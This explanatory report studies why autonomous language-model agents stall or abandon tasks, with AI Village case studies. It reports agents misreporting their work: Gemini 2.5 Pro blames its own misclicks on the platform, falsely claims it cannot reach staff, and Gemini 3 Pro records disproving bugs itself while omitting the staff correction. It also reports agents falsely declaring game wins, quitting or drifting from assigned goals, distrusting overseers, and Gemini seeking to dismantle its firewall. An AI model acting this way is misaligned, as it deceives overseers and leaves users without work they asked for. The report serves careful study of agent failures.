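# Why autonomous language-model agents stall or abandon tasks

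## What stalling is and how an agent's run ends

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results, often for hours and without a person watching each step. People use such agents to write software, process business records and operate desktop programs. Many of their failures happen because the agent refuses, something blocks it, or the work is too hard for it. In other cases, none of these applies, but the agent keeps acting without making progress or hands back half-done work that it could have finished.

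Stalling means continuing to act without moving the assigned task forward. Abandonment means ending the task unfinished, or replacing it with another activity, when the agent could have continued. Neither is rare in ordinary use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) questioned 73 experienced users and found that agents using time and computing power without making progress was among the failures these users met most often. Of the 23 kinds of failure in the study, this one had also been researched the least.

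### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions and tools, carries out its requests and decides when a run is over. Almost all agents work in the same cycle:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt that holds the standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, with plain text, or with both. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as run a command, click a button or send an email.
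3. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the result to the record.
4. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example of how a run ends. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It then reports that all three pass. The run ends because that last reply contains no tool call.

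Many harnesses end a run when the model sends a plain message with no tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where such a message signals that the work is complete and returns control to the user. The message may also be a follow-up question, so if nobody is there to answer, "shall I go on?" ends a run just as a final report does. The rule can also end a run by accident, because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. For this reason, *ReAct Agent*, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), waits for the model to call a special submit tool.

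Something outside the agent can also end a run. Developers usually limit the number of steps, tool calls, tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) or minutes a run may use, and the harness stops the run when it reaches the limit.

### What the model has in front of it

The model works only from what the harness sends it. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. In early 2026 the standard window for Claude models was 200,000 tokens, with a million available to some customers. All command output and every file the agent opens take up part of the window, so a long run can fill it.

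When a run nears the context limit, harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The summary always leaves something out, and Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. An agent can therefore be working from a paraphrase of its task some hours into a run.

Many agents also keep memory files, which are notes they write for themselves that the harness puts back into the context in later sessions. Anthropic introduced a tool for this in September 2025. The notes last longer than the evidence behind them, so if an agent writes down that a website is broken, later sessions start from that note without the screenshots that might have shown otherwise.

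*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between sessions. These can vary independently. A large context window does not let an agent remember earlier sessions, and an agent with a small window can complete a long task if it keeps good summaries.

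Some agents operate a computer through the screen, as a person would. The harness sends a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates, and the harness performs the click. Often the harness returns only a short acknowledgment such as "OK", so the agent sees the effect of the click only if it takes another screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, clicks can miss because the target is very small or because the harness applies the coordinates to a screen of a different size without rescaling them. Anthropic also notes that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Even when the agent does take another screenshot, a click that misses a working button can produce the same image as a click that hits a broken one.

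### Four patterns

The documented cases of stalling and abandonment fall into four patterns, named for what an agent does and writes rather than for what goes on inside the model.

*Blaming the environment* is attributing a failure to the computer, the website or the existing code without checking whether the agent caused it. The check matters because websites do break. Agents can also make the opposite error and overlook an obstacle in the environment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command failed for lack of permission and which kept issuing commands as though it had succeeded.

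*Waiting for outside help* means using calls to pause, message other people or check for their replies when the agent could do something useful itself. Waiting counts as an ordinary action. For example, Anthropic's computer tools include one that pauses for up to 300 seconds, and an agent can call it repeatedly.

*Drifting to unrelated activity* means replacing the task with something else. Often the agent does busywork instead, such as making a tracking spreadsheet nobody asked for or going through an inbox again. This looks like work but does not serve the assigned goal.

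*Early stopping* is ending a run with the task unfinished and much of the allowance left. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested agents on 100 research tasks, describes a clear case. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max wrote up a hypothesis, then stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, ending with "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiment and scored zero. The closing line is also a mild form of permission-seeking, which is asking whether to continue when the instructions already settle the question.

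Studies differ on how much of its allowance an agent must leave unused for a run to count as ending early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls a termination premature whenever the last output fails the task's end requirements, however much of the allowance remains. In *SkillHorizon*, a benchmark of simulated business tasks, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) count failed runs that met less than a quarter of their goals and left more than half of their tool calls unused. The stricter count is more useful here because it leaves out agents that worked nearly to the limit and fell short.

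The patterns also overlap. An agent can blame a website, email someone to fix it, and then spend the afternoon checking for a reply.

### What does not count

A refusal is a different event, in which the model declines the request, usually because it judges the request harmful. Anthropic's software records refusals under their own stop reason, so they are fairly easy to filter out.

Lack of ability is harder to separate from stalling. An agent that tries one sensible approach after another and runs out of calls has failed without stalling. Mittal and colleagues likewise excluded pure capability limits and service outages from their study of how agents conduct delegated work. But inability often comes just before a stall. An agent that cannot click a small button may turn to its email instead. It lacked a skill, but it also dropped a task that it might have advanced some other way.

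An agent that stops early can falsely claim to have finished or honestly list what remains. The honest list is much better for the user, though the work is equally unfinished. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, sorts failed runs into those that used up their allowance and those in which the agent declared success but then failed verification.

Agents are sometimes right to stop. An agent that needs a payment approved but has no authority to approve it should ask, and an agent facing a real outage may have nothing left to try. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive. The agent is doing its job even though it spends nearly all of its time waiting.

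Giving up on a hopeless task can also be worthwhile. *BAGEN* (2026) tested ending a run as soon as the model itself predicted that the task was infeasible. Depending on the model, this saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether an early end is a fault therefore depends on whether the agent still had a useful action available and whether it had looked for one.

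### Two measures

Two ratios put rough numbers on this:

unused allowance = 1 − (calls used / calls allowed)

progress share = calls that changed the task's state / all calls

The number of calls an agent leaves unused depends on the limit it was given. Liu and colleagues first run each task with a scripted solver known to succeed. They allow the agent as many calls as the solver made, plus half the number the solver used for business work rather than look-ups.

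In an invented example, an agent must enter 40 supplier invoices into a ledger, using one call to open each invoice and one to enter it. The scripted solver needs 80 calls, 40 of which change the ledger, so the allowance under their formula is 80 + 20 = 100 calls.

In the first run, the agent enters eight invoices in 16 calls. When the entry form then fails to save, the agent emails the office manager that the form is broken and uses its remaining 83 calls to check the inbox. In the second run, the agent enters two invoices in four calls, writes that the remaining invoices can follow the same method, and asks whether it should proceed.

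| Invented run | Calls used | Invoices entered | Unused allowance | Progress share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted solver | 80 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Inbox checker | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Early quitter | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Finding what went wrong in each run requires the unused allowance, the progress share and the count of finished work. The inbox checker looks diligent if we consider only how much allowance it left unused, and the early quitter has as good a progress share as the solver.

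Progress share can also mislead, because reading and testing lower it even though good work needs them. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, the model made five calls and only the edit changed anything, so its progress share was 0.2 even though it fully succeeded. Useless changes, meanwhile, raise the ratio. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, one agent created the new Excel sheet it was asked for, failed to signal that it was done, and kept adding sheets. Each extra sheet changed the workbook and so would raise the agent's progress share. The ratio therefore means little except when compared with a competent run of the same task, and someone still has to decide which changes served the goal.

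### What the evidence can establish

Evidence about stalling comes in three kinds, and they support different claims.

In field observation, researchers watch one or a few agents work in a real or open-ended setting. This can show that a behavior happens and in what order events occurred, for instance that a missed click came before the bug report. It cannot give a rate, and it is weak evidence about causes, because the model, the harness, the task and any human help all vary together. User reports are also biased because people choose what to post. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 (2.7%) that described a failure of delegated work. That percentage is not a failure rate, and they used the posts only to learn what kinds of failure exist.

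Benchmark counts come from many runs under fixed conditions. Liu and colleagues ran five models on 1,050 tasks each, which is enough to estimate how often failed runs end with most of the allowance unused, at least for those models in that harness. Counts are less reliable for explaining why runs fail. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs, and checked its labels against human experts on 40 of them. Agreement between the model and the humans was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while agreement between the human annotators was lower, at 0.61. Even a label that everyone accepts is an interpretation of the transcript, and it does not show that the run would have gone better without the supposed cause.

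*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) changed only the action budget stated in the prompt for agents searching a source that kept failing. When the budget doubled from eight actions to sixteen, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often. Some of the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

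A comparison can also help rule out a suspected cause. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to package their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. The harness cut off 21 of 60 runs when their budgets ran out, and the agents chose to end the other 39, one of them with a partial file of 49 answers and almost 4.95 million tokens left. With the cut-off disabled, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short.

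These comparisons can only test factors that the experimenter can change. Outside researchers can edit a prompt or remove a limit, but they cannot retrain a company's closed model to see whether its training made it stop.

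## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village: misclicks reported as bugs

The AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage runs through its website AI Digest, is one of the few settings where agents run long enough for people to watch a stall develop over months. Since April 2025 Sage has given language models from several companies a computer each, put them in a shared group chat and set them goals that last days or weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025, and by November 2026 it had run for 2,038 hours and taken more than 358,000 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. For much of that time it reported its own misclicks as faults in the computer or the website, and it repeatedly dropped its assigned goals to document these supposed faults.

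### The set-up

The agents work in the usual loop of tool calls and results. The Village's director, Adam Binksmith, explains in *How the AI Village works* that the server takes a screenshot after every action. An agent therefore always sees the screen after a click, but an unchanged screen doesn't show whether the agent missed the button or the button is broken.

Each prompt contains a staff-written description of the situation, the agent's own memory file, and recent events, including chat messages and the agent's latest actions. About every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The new entry goes at the end of the file, and a fresh session begins. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. Because the file carries over from one goal to the next, a note an agent writes in June can still affect what it does in December.

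Sage normally runs one copy of each model and gives it a Linux computer, internet access and a Google account. The project started with four agents working two hours each weekday. A little over a year later, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The goals are open-ended, such as raising money for charity or reducing global poverty. Staff try not to interfere. Binksmith estimates they send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week.

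### The merch store and the plea for help

On 26 June 2025 Sage told its four agents to open online merchandise stores and compete for the highest profit. Gemini had just fixed what seems to have been a real software fault. For several days its clicks had not registered and its typing had frozen. AI Digest's *Holiday*, the page for the break before the contest, describes how Gemini downloaded the Firefox source code, searched it from the command line and traced the problem to a graphics error. While working on the problem, it also asked Google for help on Twitter and included its own password in the message. By the day before the contest, it had restored the browser by turning off hardware acceleration.

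During the contest, Gemini spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong places, according to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's own review. The agent recorded these failures in its memory as interface errors. It reported frozen upload windows, garbled terminal output and an email program that put subject lines in the address field.

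On 9 July, Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without verifying an email address. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes part of the article, in which the agent blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and denied that its strategy or effort was at fault. In a longer extract in Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, the agent also claimed that it could not contact the administrators, although it had already emailed the project's help address, received a reply and ignored the reply.

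Gemini was also less stuck than it claimed. When Binksmith checked the accounts at the end of the contest, it had four orders, $106 in revenue and $22 in profit, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), the page for the July break. Gemini came last, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made $126 in profit, but it had a working store, and Binksmith suspected that it had not checked its orders page recently.

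According to a summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Gemini never listed a product, but the staff's figures contradict this. Claude models write these summaries for the project's timeline, with a warning that they may be inaccurate. Much of the detail about later weeks comes from the same timeline. The staff messages and agent statements it reproduces are better evidence than the summaries.

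### From complaints to a catalogue

Gemini kept reporting faults after the contest and began naming them. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by outside observers Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a week in which it led the other agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. It gave its failures names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". When the assigned goal was to write for Substack, a newsletter platform, it published 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". The names themselves may have done some harm, because an agent can keep adding new examples to a named problem for months after a failed click.

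In the week of 8 December 2025 the agents could choose their own goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, spent the first two days classifying obstacles. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), their "Atlas of Friction" had entries for "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". On 9 December Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behavior from their computers nearly always came from their own accidental inputs, and that the two Gemini models were particularly prone to misreading their mistakes.

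Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this at once. It wrote that the failures were "likely my own user errors" and that more documentation would waste time. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it recorded the message in its memory as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation", an event that had invalidated its "entire operational framework". The entry correctly attributed the catalogue to the agent's own mistakes, but it turned a short staff reminder into another dramatic event.

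Gemini 3 Pro first asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. When the bugs did not reappear, it wrote in its memory that it had disproved them itself through rigorous testing, and left out Binksmith's message.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then spent two and a half days trying to receive one file from another agent. It tried email, shared links and download commands before Gemini 3 Pro sent the file through the chat in 24 pieces. The effort was perhaps not worthwhile, but the agent kept changing its approach, so the delay looks more like inability than stalling.

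The chess tournament the following week is a clearer case of abandonment. All the agents had trouble moving pieces on Lichess, a free chess website. On the last day, 19 December, Gemini wrote to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs", and the staff replied that with so little time left, Gemini could do its best with workarounds. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini then called the staff's conduct "deeply disappointing", concluded that quitting was the only logical choice, and appointed itself the tournament's historian.

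Other agents got around the problem by using the site's programming interface, which accepts moves as typed commands. Claude Opus 4.5 switched to it after failing in 28 sessions in a row to make a single move by clicking, and finished with 91 moves, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*. Nearly every other agent switched within hours. Gemini had generated an access token for the interface earlier in the week on behalf of a DeepSeek agent, though the token did not work. When Opus 4.5 reported its 91 moves, Gemini cited the number as proof of the platform's "complete collapse".

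Only ten days separated Binksmith's correction from this withdrawal.

### How a note turns into evidence

Tekofsky suggests that memory explains part of this pattern. In the merch contest, she writes, the interface errors that Gemini had logged led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. Combined with the way the Village handles memory, the explanation works as follows:

1. The agent clicks slightly off target and the screen does not change.
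2. It writes that the button is unresponsive. This is a possible explanation, and the screenshot does not contradict it.
3. Within about 40 actions it saves its notes. The claim that the button is broken goes into the memory file, while the screenshot that might have shown a near miss disappears from the context.
4. The next session opens with the note, which the agent now reads as an established fact about its computer.
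5. The next misclick fits the note, so the agent counts it as confirmation and adds another entry.

Shortening the file could make matters worse, because an agent that has to cut its notes is more likely to keep "file uploads are broken" than the coordinates it clicked each time. The Village has a tool for searching its history, but it relies on another model reading the old chat messages, so a search for past upload problems would mostly return the agent's own bug reports.

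A hypothetical calculation shows how much the notes could matter. Suppose that one failed click in twenty comes from a real fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. Repeating the same click with the same result gives the agent almost no new evidence. If the agent treats each repeat as doubling the odds, however, it reaches 32 to 19 after five repeats, a probability of 63%. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, the next session starts at 32 to 19 instead of 1 to 19, and one more failure raises the probability to 77%. Language models do not do this calculation when they click, but an agent that treats its old conclusions as evidence will also become more confident that the fault is real.

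The agent could tell a misclick from a bug by taking an action whose result would differ between the two, such as zooming in before clicking, using the keyboard instead, or asking another agent to open the same page.

The memory explanation works well for how the claims grew from single faults into a catalogue and why they persisted across unrelated goals. It works less well for the first wrong diagnosis, which came before any note. Other agents also mistook their own errors for bugs. During the merch contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button it thought was broken, until a viewer pointed out that the store's name was too long.

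### How the reports spread

Every agent's prompt includes recent messages from the group chat, so when one agent reports a bug, the others read the report as coming from a colleague. Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz write that the Claude models, usually the steadiest in the group, picked up Gemini's technical-sounding vocabulary and stopped attempting tasks they could do. The agents also came to distrust the people who could have corrected them. At various times they accused the staff of gaslighting, and once they agreed that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

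In the first week of September 2025, a whole group of agents dropped its goal in this way. The agents were supposed to hold debates. On the third day Binksmith reminded them of the goal, wrote that almost all the bugs they had reported were misclicks or misunderstandings, and advised "a very strong prior on operator error". According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, the agents spent the last two days on bug trackers and escalation memos instead of debating. Gemini kept trying to file a report on the state of the platform and took its trouble sending the report as further proof of the platform's problems. It then announced that it would wait for the administrators to respond.

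The agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs on their list. Claude Opus 4.1 read this as support for Binksmith's view. The figure is only a rough guide, because a real but intermittent fault may not reappear, and an agent that misses the same button twice will record its mistake as a reproduced bug.

It is hard to determine how much of this was contagion. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their article as far from rigorous, and they don't count the tasks that agents skipped after reading a bug report. Some agents may have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently, since they were all weak at clicking. OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had reflexively blamed platform bugs when simpler checks were available. The habit continued into 2026. According to the timeline summary for a week in February of that year, AI Digest noted that the bugs agents reported still almost always turned out to be their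 own errors.

Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, Sage gave a Village goal to a single agent working alone, and these agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. This is consistent with agents getting in each other's way, but it does not show that bug reports were the reason. Other false claims also spread through the chat, including a contact list that o3 invented.

### Attempts at repair

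The day after the plea for help, a staff member named Zak examined Gemini's computer. He found that the agent was misclicking because it was not properly using a tool for looking up the exact coordinates of items on the screen. The staff restarted the system and talked with the agent until its messages became calmer. Gemini agents now receive an extra instruction to always look up coordinates before clicking.

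The repair got Gemini working again, but Gemini still explained failures the same way. A week later, it emailed the help desk about "critical" problems with a "Continue" button. A viewer worked out that the form was rejecting Gemini's shirt price because it was below the cost of making the shirts.

In the week of 29 September 2025, Sage asked the agents to give each other therapy for their recurring problems. Each agent described a habit that held it back and a short prompt, or "nudge", that others could send when they saw it. Gemini named its tendency to diagnose the platform when it should be looking for a workaround. In one example of a successful nudge from AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, Gemini had posted the same message, about waiting for GPT-5, eleven times in 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1 asked what simple thing Gemini could do right away, and Gemini thanked it and broke the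 loop.

The model-written summary describes Gemini's later silences, one of them longer than 175 minutes, as the greatest success of the week. The silences are weak evidence of recovery, because an agent that stops posting about waiting may still be waiting, and Gemini sometimes relapsed into announcing that it was waiting silently. The agents did come up with the useful rule of changing approach whenever the same action fails twice with the same result, since a third identical attempt would add almost no information. But Grok 4, which had just been nudged for pressing Enter more than 20 times, repeated the pattern dozens of times over the following days, and Gemini was building its Atlas of Friction about two months later.

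By June 2026, Gemini's notes described its computer as hostile rather than just faulty. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes the "Hostile Environment Manifesto", where Gemini claimed to have proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". In the week of 15 June, its group was supposed to complete as many games as possible, but Gemini completed none. It reached the 58th cycle of an investigation into suspected attacks on its environment, centered on a text adventure based on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. GPT-5.4 finished the same game that week with the full 400 points, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026).

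On 22 June Tekofsky asked every agent to help. They could take over Gemini's computer remotely, and she told them to stay true to what they thought was logical and real. Fifteen agents arrived in the chat while Gemini was looking for tools to dismantle its firewall, which it believed was part of a network blockade. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the others steered it toward simple tests. One fetched a web page from the command line, and another simulated a software installation without changing anything. Both tests worked. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal firewall behavior. Gemini then wrote that the results disproved its hypothesis and formally retracted the hostile-adversary framework. By AI Village's count, the conversation took nine minutes.

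The tests probably helped because the blockade theory implied that the computer could not reach the network, which anyone could check in seconds. Gemini could have done so a week earlier. A claim that a button ignores clicks is harder to test when the agent testing it also misclicks. But the staff cannot tell which part of the intervention mattered, because Gemini received test results, arguments and pressure from 15 colleagues all at once.

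The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later. The agent accepted assigned goals again and tried to reach them, but AI Village found it no better at them than before, and it went back to treating its misclicks as bugs. The memory explanation predicts about this much improvement. The new notes kept the idea of an adversary out of later sessions, but they could not make the agent click more accurately or improve its first explanation of a failed click.

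AI Digest's November profile is less positive. According to its model-written summary, the retraction did not hold for long. In between, Gemini wrote serial fiction from July, passing 3,000 chapters by mid-October, and then more than 4,400 poems, while Claude Opus 4.8 handled much of the publishing, titling and checking. This work needed little precise clicking, and Gemini did not stall on it as it had before. Its next project required it to test a website. It reported that search and filters were "completely broken" and later conceded that its method was flawed.

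### One copy with one memory

Sage presents the Village as a way to show that a behavior can occur. Tekofsky points out that with one copy of each model and one memory per copy, nobody can separate a model's tendencies from that agent's history. She asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern.

Gemini 3 Pro is a partial comparison because it comes from the same company but has its own memory. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, it invented named bugs, which suggests that the two models share this tendency. But it had spent weeks reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages in the chat, so the two cases are hardly independent. Tekofsky also found that Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks without expressing distress.

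Reports from outside the Village describe Gemini blaming itself, whereas the Village agent mostly blamed its surroundings. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* quotes replies in which Gemini called itself a failure and a disgrace after it had trouble with a task. Researchers have since run experiments on distress in models, which relate to the question of training.

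Some of the faults were real. Besides the Firefox problem, the Village's own software had an issue with Gemini's terminal during the merch contest, and the November profile describes the agent's text-input and browser difficulties as genuine. Gemini would never have repaired its browser if it had assumed every failure was its own mistake, but it usually diagnosed failures without checking first.

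The agent's visible reasoning is weak evidence of what it believed. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed thoughts had become relaxed and often treated problems as misclicks, while its chat messages and memory still described platform failures. They suspect that a smaller model now summarizes the original reasoning in its own voice, a guess based on the change in tone and what they took to be a leaked prompt. If the displayed thoughts are accurate, Gemini sometimes reported bugs after recognizing its own mistakes, but if another model is paraphrasing, the mismatch may not be evidence of anything about Gemini.

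Running fresh copies could settle some of this. Sage once ran two copies of the same model, when it added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in different software, and over four months the staff noticed no major difference in competence. That compared harnesses. To test the memory explanation, the harness and tasks would have to stay the same while the notes changed:

| Agent | Memory at the start | Group chat | What it would isolate |
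|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Empty | None | How often the model blames the interface without any history |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The Village agent's notes | None | What the accumulated notes add |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same notes, with false bug reports rewritten as misclicks | None | Whether the bug reports matter, or just a long memory |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Village agent's notes | None | Whether the notes can pass the habit to another model |
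| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Empty | Other agents reporting bugs | What the chat adds without old notes |

The useful measure would be the share of failed clicks that an agent reports as bugs, because the number of bug reports also rises when an agent misclicks more. If memory drives the pattern, the fresh copies should miss about as often as the Village agent but report a smaller share of their misses as bugs at first, and a larger share as their notes build up. If they report just as large a share from the first hour, the tendency comes from the model or the harness. Each row would need several copies, since a single early mistake might change the rest of one copy's run.

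Part of the question can be studied without new runs, because AI Village has released nearly all of its data to researchers on request, including screenshots and the agents' memories. They could compare what Gemini wrote about a failed click just before and just after a false bug note entered its memory, or check whether other agents began reporting a particular bug only after Gemini had posted about it. The experiments can only be run while Google still offers Gemini 2.5 Pro.

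## OpenAI models in the AI Village: spreadsheets, inboxes and waiting

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually dropped a goal after deciding that something was broken, but the OpenAI models in the same Village often stalled without reporting a fault. They paused, repeated a status message, checked their email again, or worked on a spreadsheet unrelated to the goal. It is unclear why they did these things when useful work was available.

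### Pausing and repeating in spring 2025

GPT-4o was one of the four agents that began the Village's first goal, a charity fundraiser, in April 2025. It had a tool for pausing itself. After the first week, Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* that GPT-4o had paused for a few seconds at a time, then for a minute, and then for 12 hours just as the day's run began, so it missed the entire two-hour run. Binksmith did not know the cause. Tekofsky had no explanation either in *Season 1 Recap*, written after the staff had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1.

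AI Digest's *GPT-4o* lists 18 active hours over 12 days, or 1.5 hours a day. AI Digest's *o1* lists 30 hours over 13 days, or 2.3 hours a day, for another OpenAI model that started on the same day. If the site leaves pauses out of active time, GPT-4o worked about a third less per day than o1, which is a rough estimate of the time it lost.

GPT-4.1, by contrast, kept posting messages while it waited in early May for o3, a newer OpenAI model, to release email drafts that o3 had marked as locked. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, it posted more than 40 nearly identical messages in 30 minutes, each saying it had checked the drafts folder and was pausing. The summary also gives the interval between messages as 10 to 15 seconds. That rate would produce at least 120 messages in half an hour, so they probably came in bursts. The staff's account supports the general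 picture, as Tekofsky writes that they ended up prompting GPT-4.1 to go to sleep.

The harness may explain part of both habits. The Village's loop does not stop by itself, so an agent with nothing to do must still take some action. GPT-4o paused, and GPT-4.1 announced that it was pausing. Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*, attributes most of the difference in chattiness between models to the harness and the speed of each company's servers. Still, GPT-4.1 kept repeating itself after people had asked it several times to stop, and it repeatedly acknowledged those requests.

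### o3 and the help desk

In the same month, after the fundraiser had closed at $1,984, the agents were planning a new project called One-Million-Reach, but Gemini could not open the project's Google Drive folder. On the second day of the problem, o3 sent the help desk a message headed "Escalation #4" that asked for a response within two hours. It then checked Gmail about every ten minutes, but the help desk never replied.

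This account comes from AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, a model-written summary. Tekofsky's recap confirms that document sharing was a constant problem in those last days but does not mention the polling, so the summary is the only source for the ten-minute interval. AI Digest's *o3* gives better evidence that o3 had the habit. It reproduces the titles o3 gave its last five computer sessions, on 28 November 2025. Three were Gmail checks that began within 22 minutes of one another. That was o3's last day in the Village, though, so a final look at the inbox would be reasonable.

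Checking for replies every ten minutes may have used about 18% of o3's actions in a session. Over its whole stay, o3 averaged 130 computer actions an hour, or about 260 in a two-hour session. If each of the 12 checks in a session took four actions, which is a guess, they used 48 in total. Checking every half hour would have taken 16 actions, and o3 would have seen a reply about ten minutes later on average. The two-hour deadline also made little sense, because it was as long as the daily session. Unless o3 wrote at the start of the session, the deadline fell after the agents had stopped for the day.

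The checks left most of the session free, and the agents used that time. Gemini, the only agent without access to the folder, wrote taglines and a week-by-week plan for two meme campaigns in the group chat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied them into the project plan. Claude also drafted a social media calendar, email templates and an agenda. o3 created the folders and a task sheet.

o3 had some reason to wait. Gemini could not open the folder, and the people at the help desk could look at Gemini's computer, so asking them once was sensible. But checking more often could not make them answer sooner, and o3 could fix at least some permission problems itself. The previous day, it had restored Claude's and GPT-4.1's access to another file by manually adding them as editors. Nobody needed the folder to pursue the project's aim of reaching a million people. Claude already ran a Twitter account where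 it could have posted Gemini's taglines that afternoon.

The agents in the famous inbox case had lost more time the day before, when three of them spent nearly an hour, about half a session, telling each other that a link returned a "not found" error.

### The missing spreadsheet

The clearest abandonment came in the week of 18 August 2025, when the staff told seven agents to complete as many computer games as possible. The agents had started their own project to collect environmental data over the preceding holiday, and the staff told them in the opening message to leave it and update their memories accordingly. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) reproduces the message.

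o3 spent nearly the whole week looking for a spreadsheet from the old project. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, describes what happened when the staff noticed on the first day and told it to follow the goal. It played the number puzzle 2048 for one session, posted that it would continue, and went straight back to the search. The agents ran three hours a day, so most of 15 hours went this way. Nothing was blocking o3, and waiting played no part.

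Binksmith offers two reasons. During the previous goal, o3 had described itself as the custodian of a master scoresheet, and it tended to take up spreadsheet work whatever the assignment. Its memory file was also full of to-do items about the missing sheet, and o3 added the new goal without deleting them, so it began each session with both. Gemini's false bug notes similarly outlasted the failed clicks that prompted them, but o3 kept an old task rather than a mistaken bug report.

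Kozobarich describes how the agents, given a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, expanded their idea in five minutes from a scavenger hunt to a worldwide "Global Data Mosaic" with buried time capsules and environmental sensors. o3 immediately started a flowchart. The spreadsheet it later searched for held this project's data.

The sheet existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it, Tekofsky reported in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, correcting Binksmith's earlier view that it probably never existed. The goal page describes o3 scrolling past clusters of untitled forms, always expecting the sheet on the next screen or two. Because o3 was looking for a title that the file did not have, more scrolling was unlikely to help.

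GPT-5 joined that same week and spent a day and a half of the five days, about 4.5 hours, on a scoresheet for the contest. It wrote sensible column headings but entered little data, and it got stuck trying to share the file with the others. It spent the rest of the week on the puzzle game Minesweeper, which it played about as well as chance because it misread the board. The scoresheet was busywork, but it was for the assigned contest and GPT-5's alternative was a game it could not play, whereas o3 left a game it could play.

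The goal page's model-written summary for that week credits Claude Opus 4.1 with finishing two games and Claude Opus 4 with one, but Binksmith looked at the screens and found that no agent had won anything. Opus 4.1 had not matched a single pair of tiles in the game it claimed, and Opus 4 had flagged four of the ten mines when it declared victory. Such errors occur because the summarizing model has no access to what happens inside the computer sessions and depends on what agents report, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the page for the project's public data. The goal page and Binksmith agree about o3, except on where it searched.

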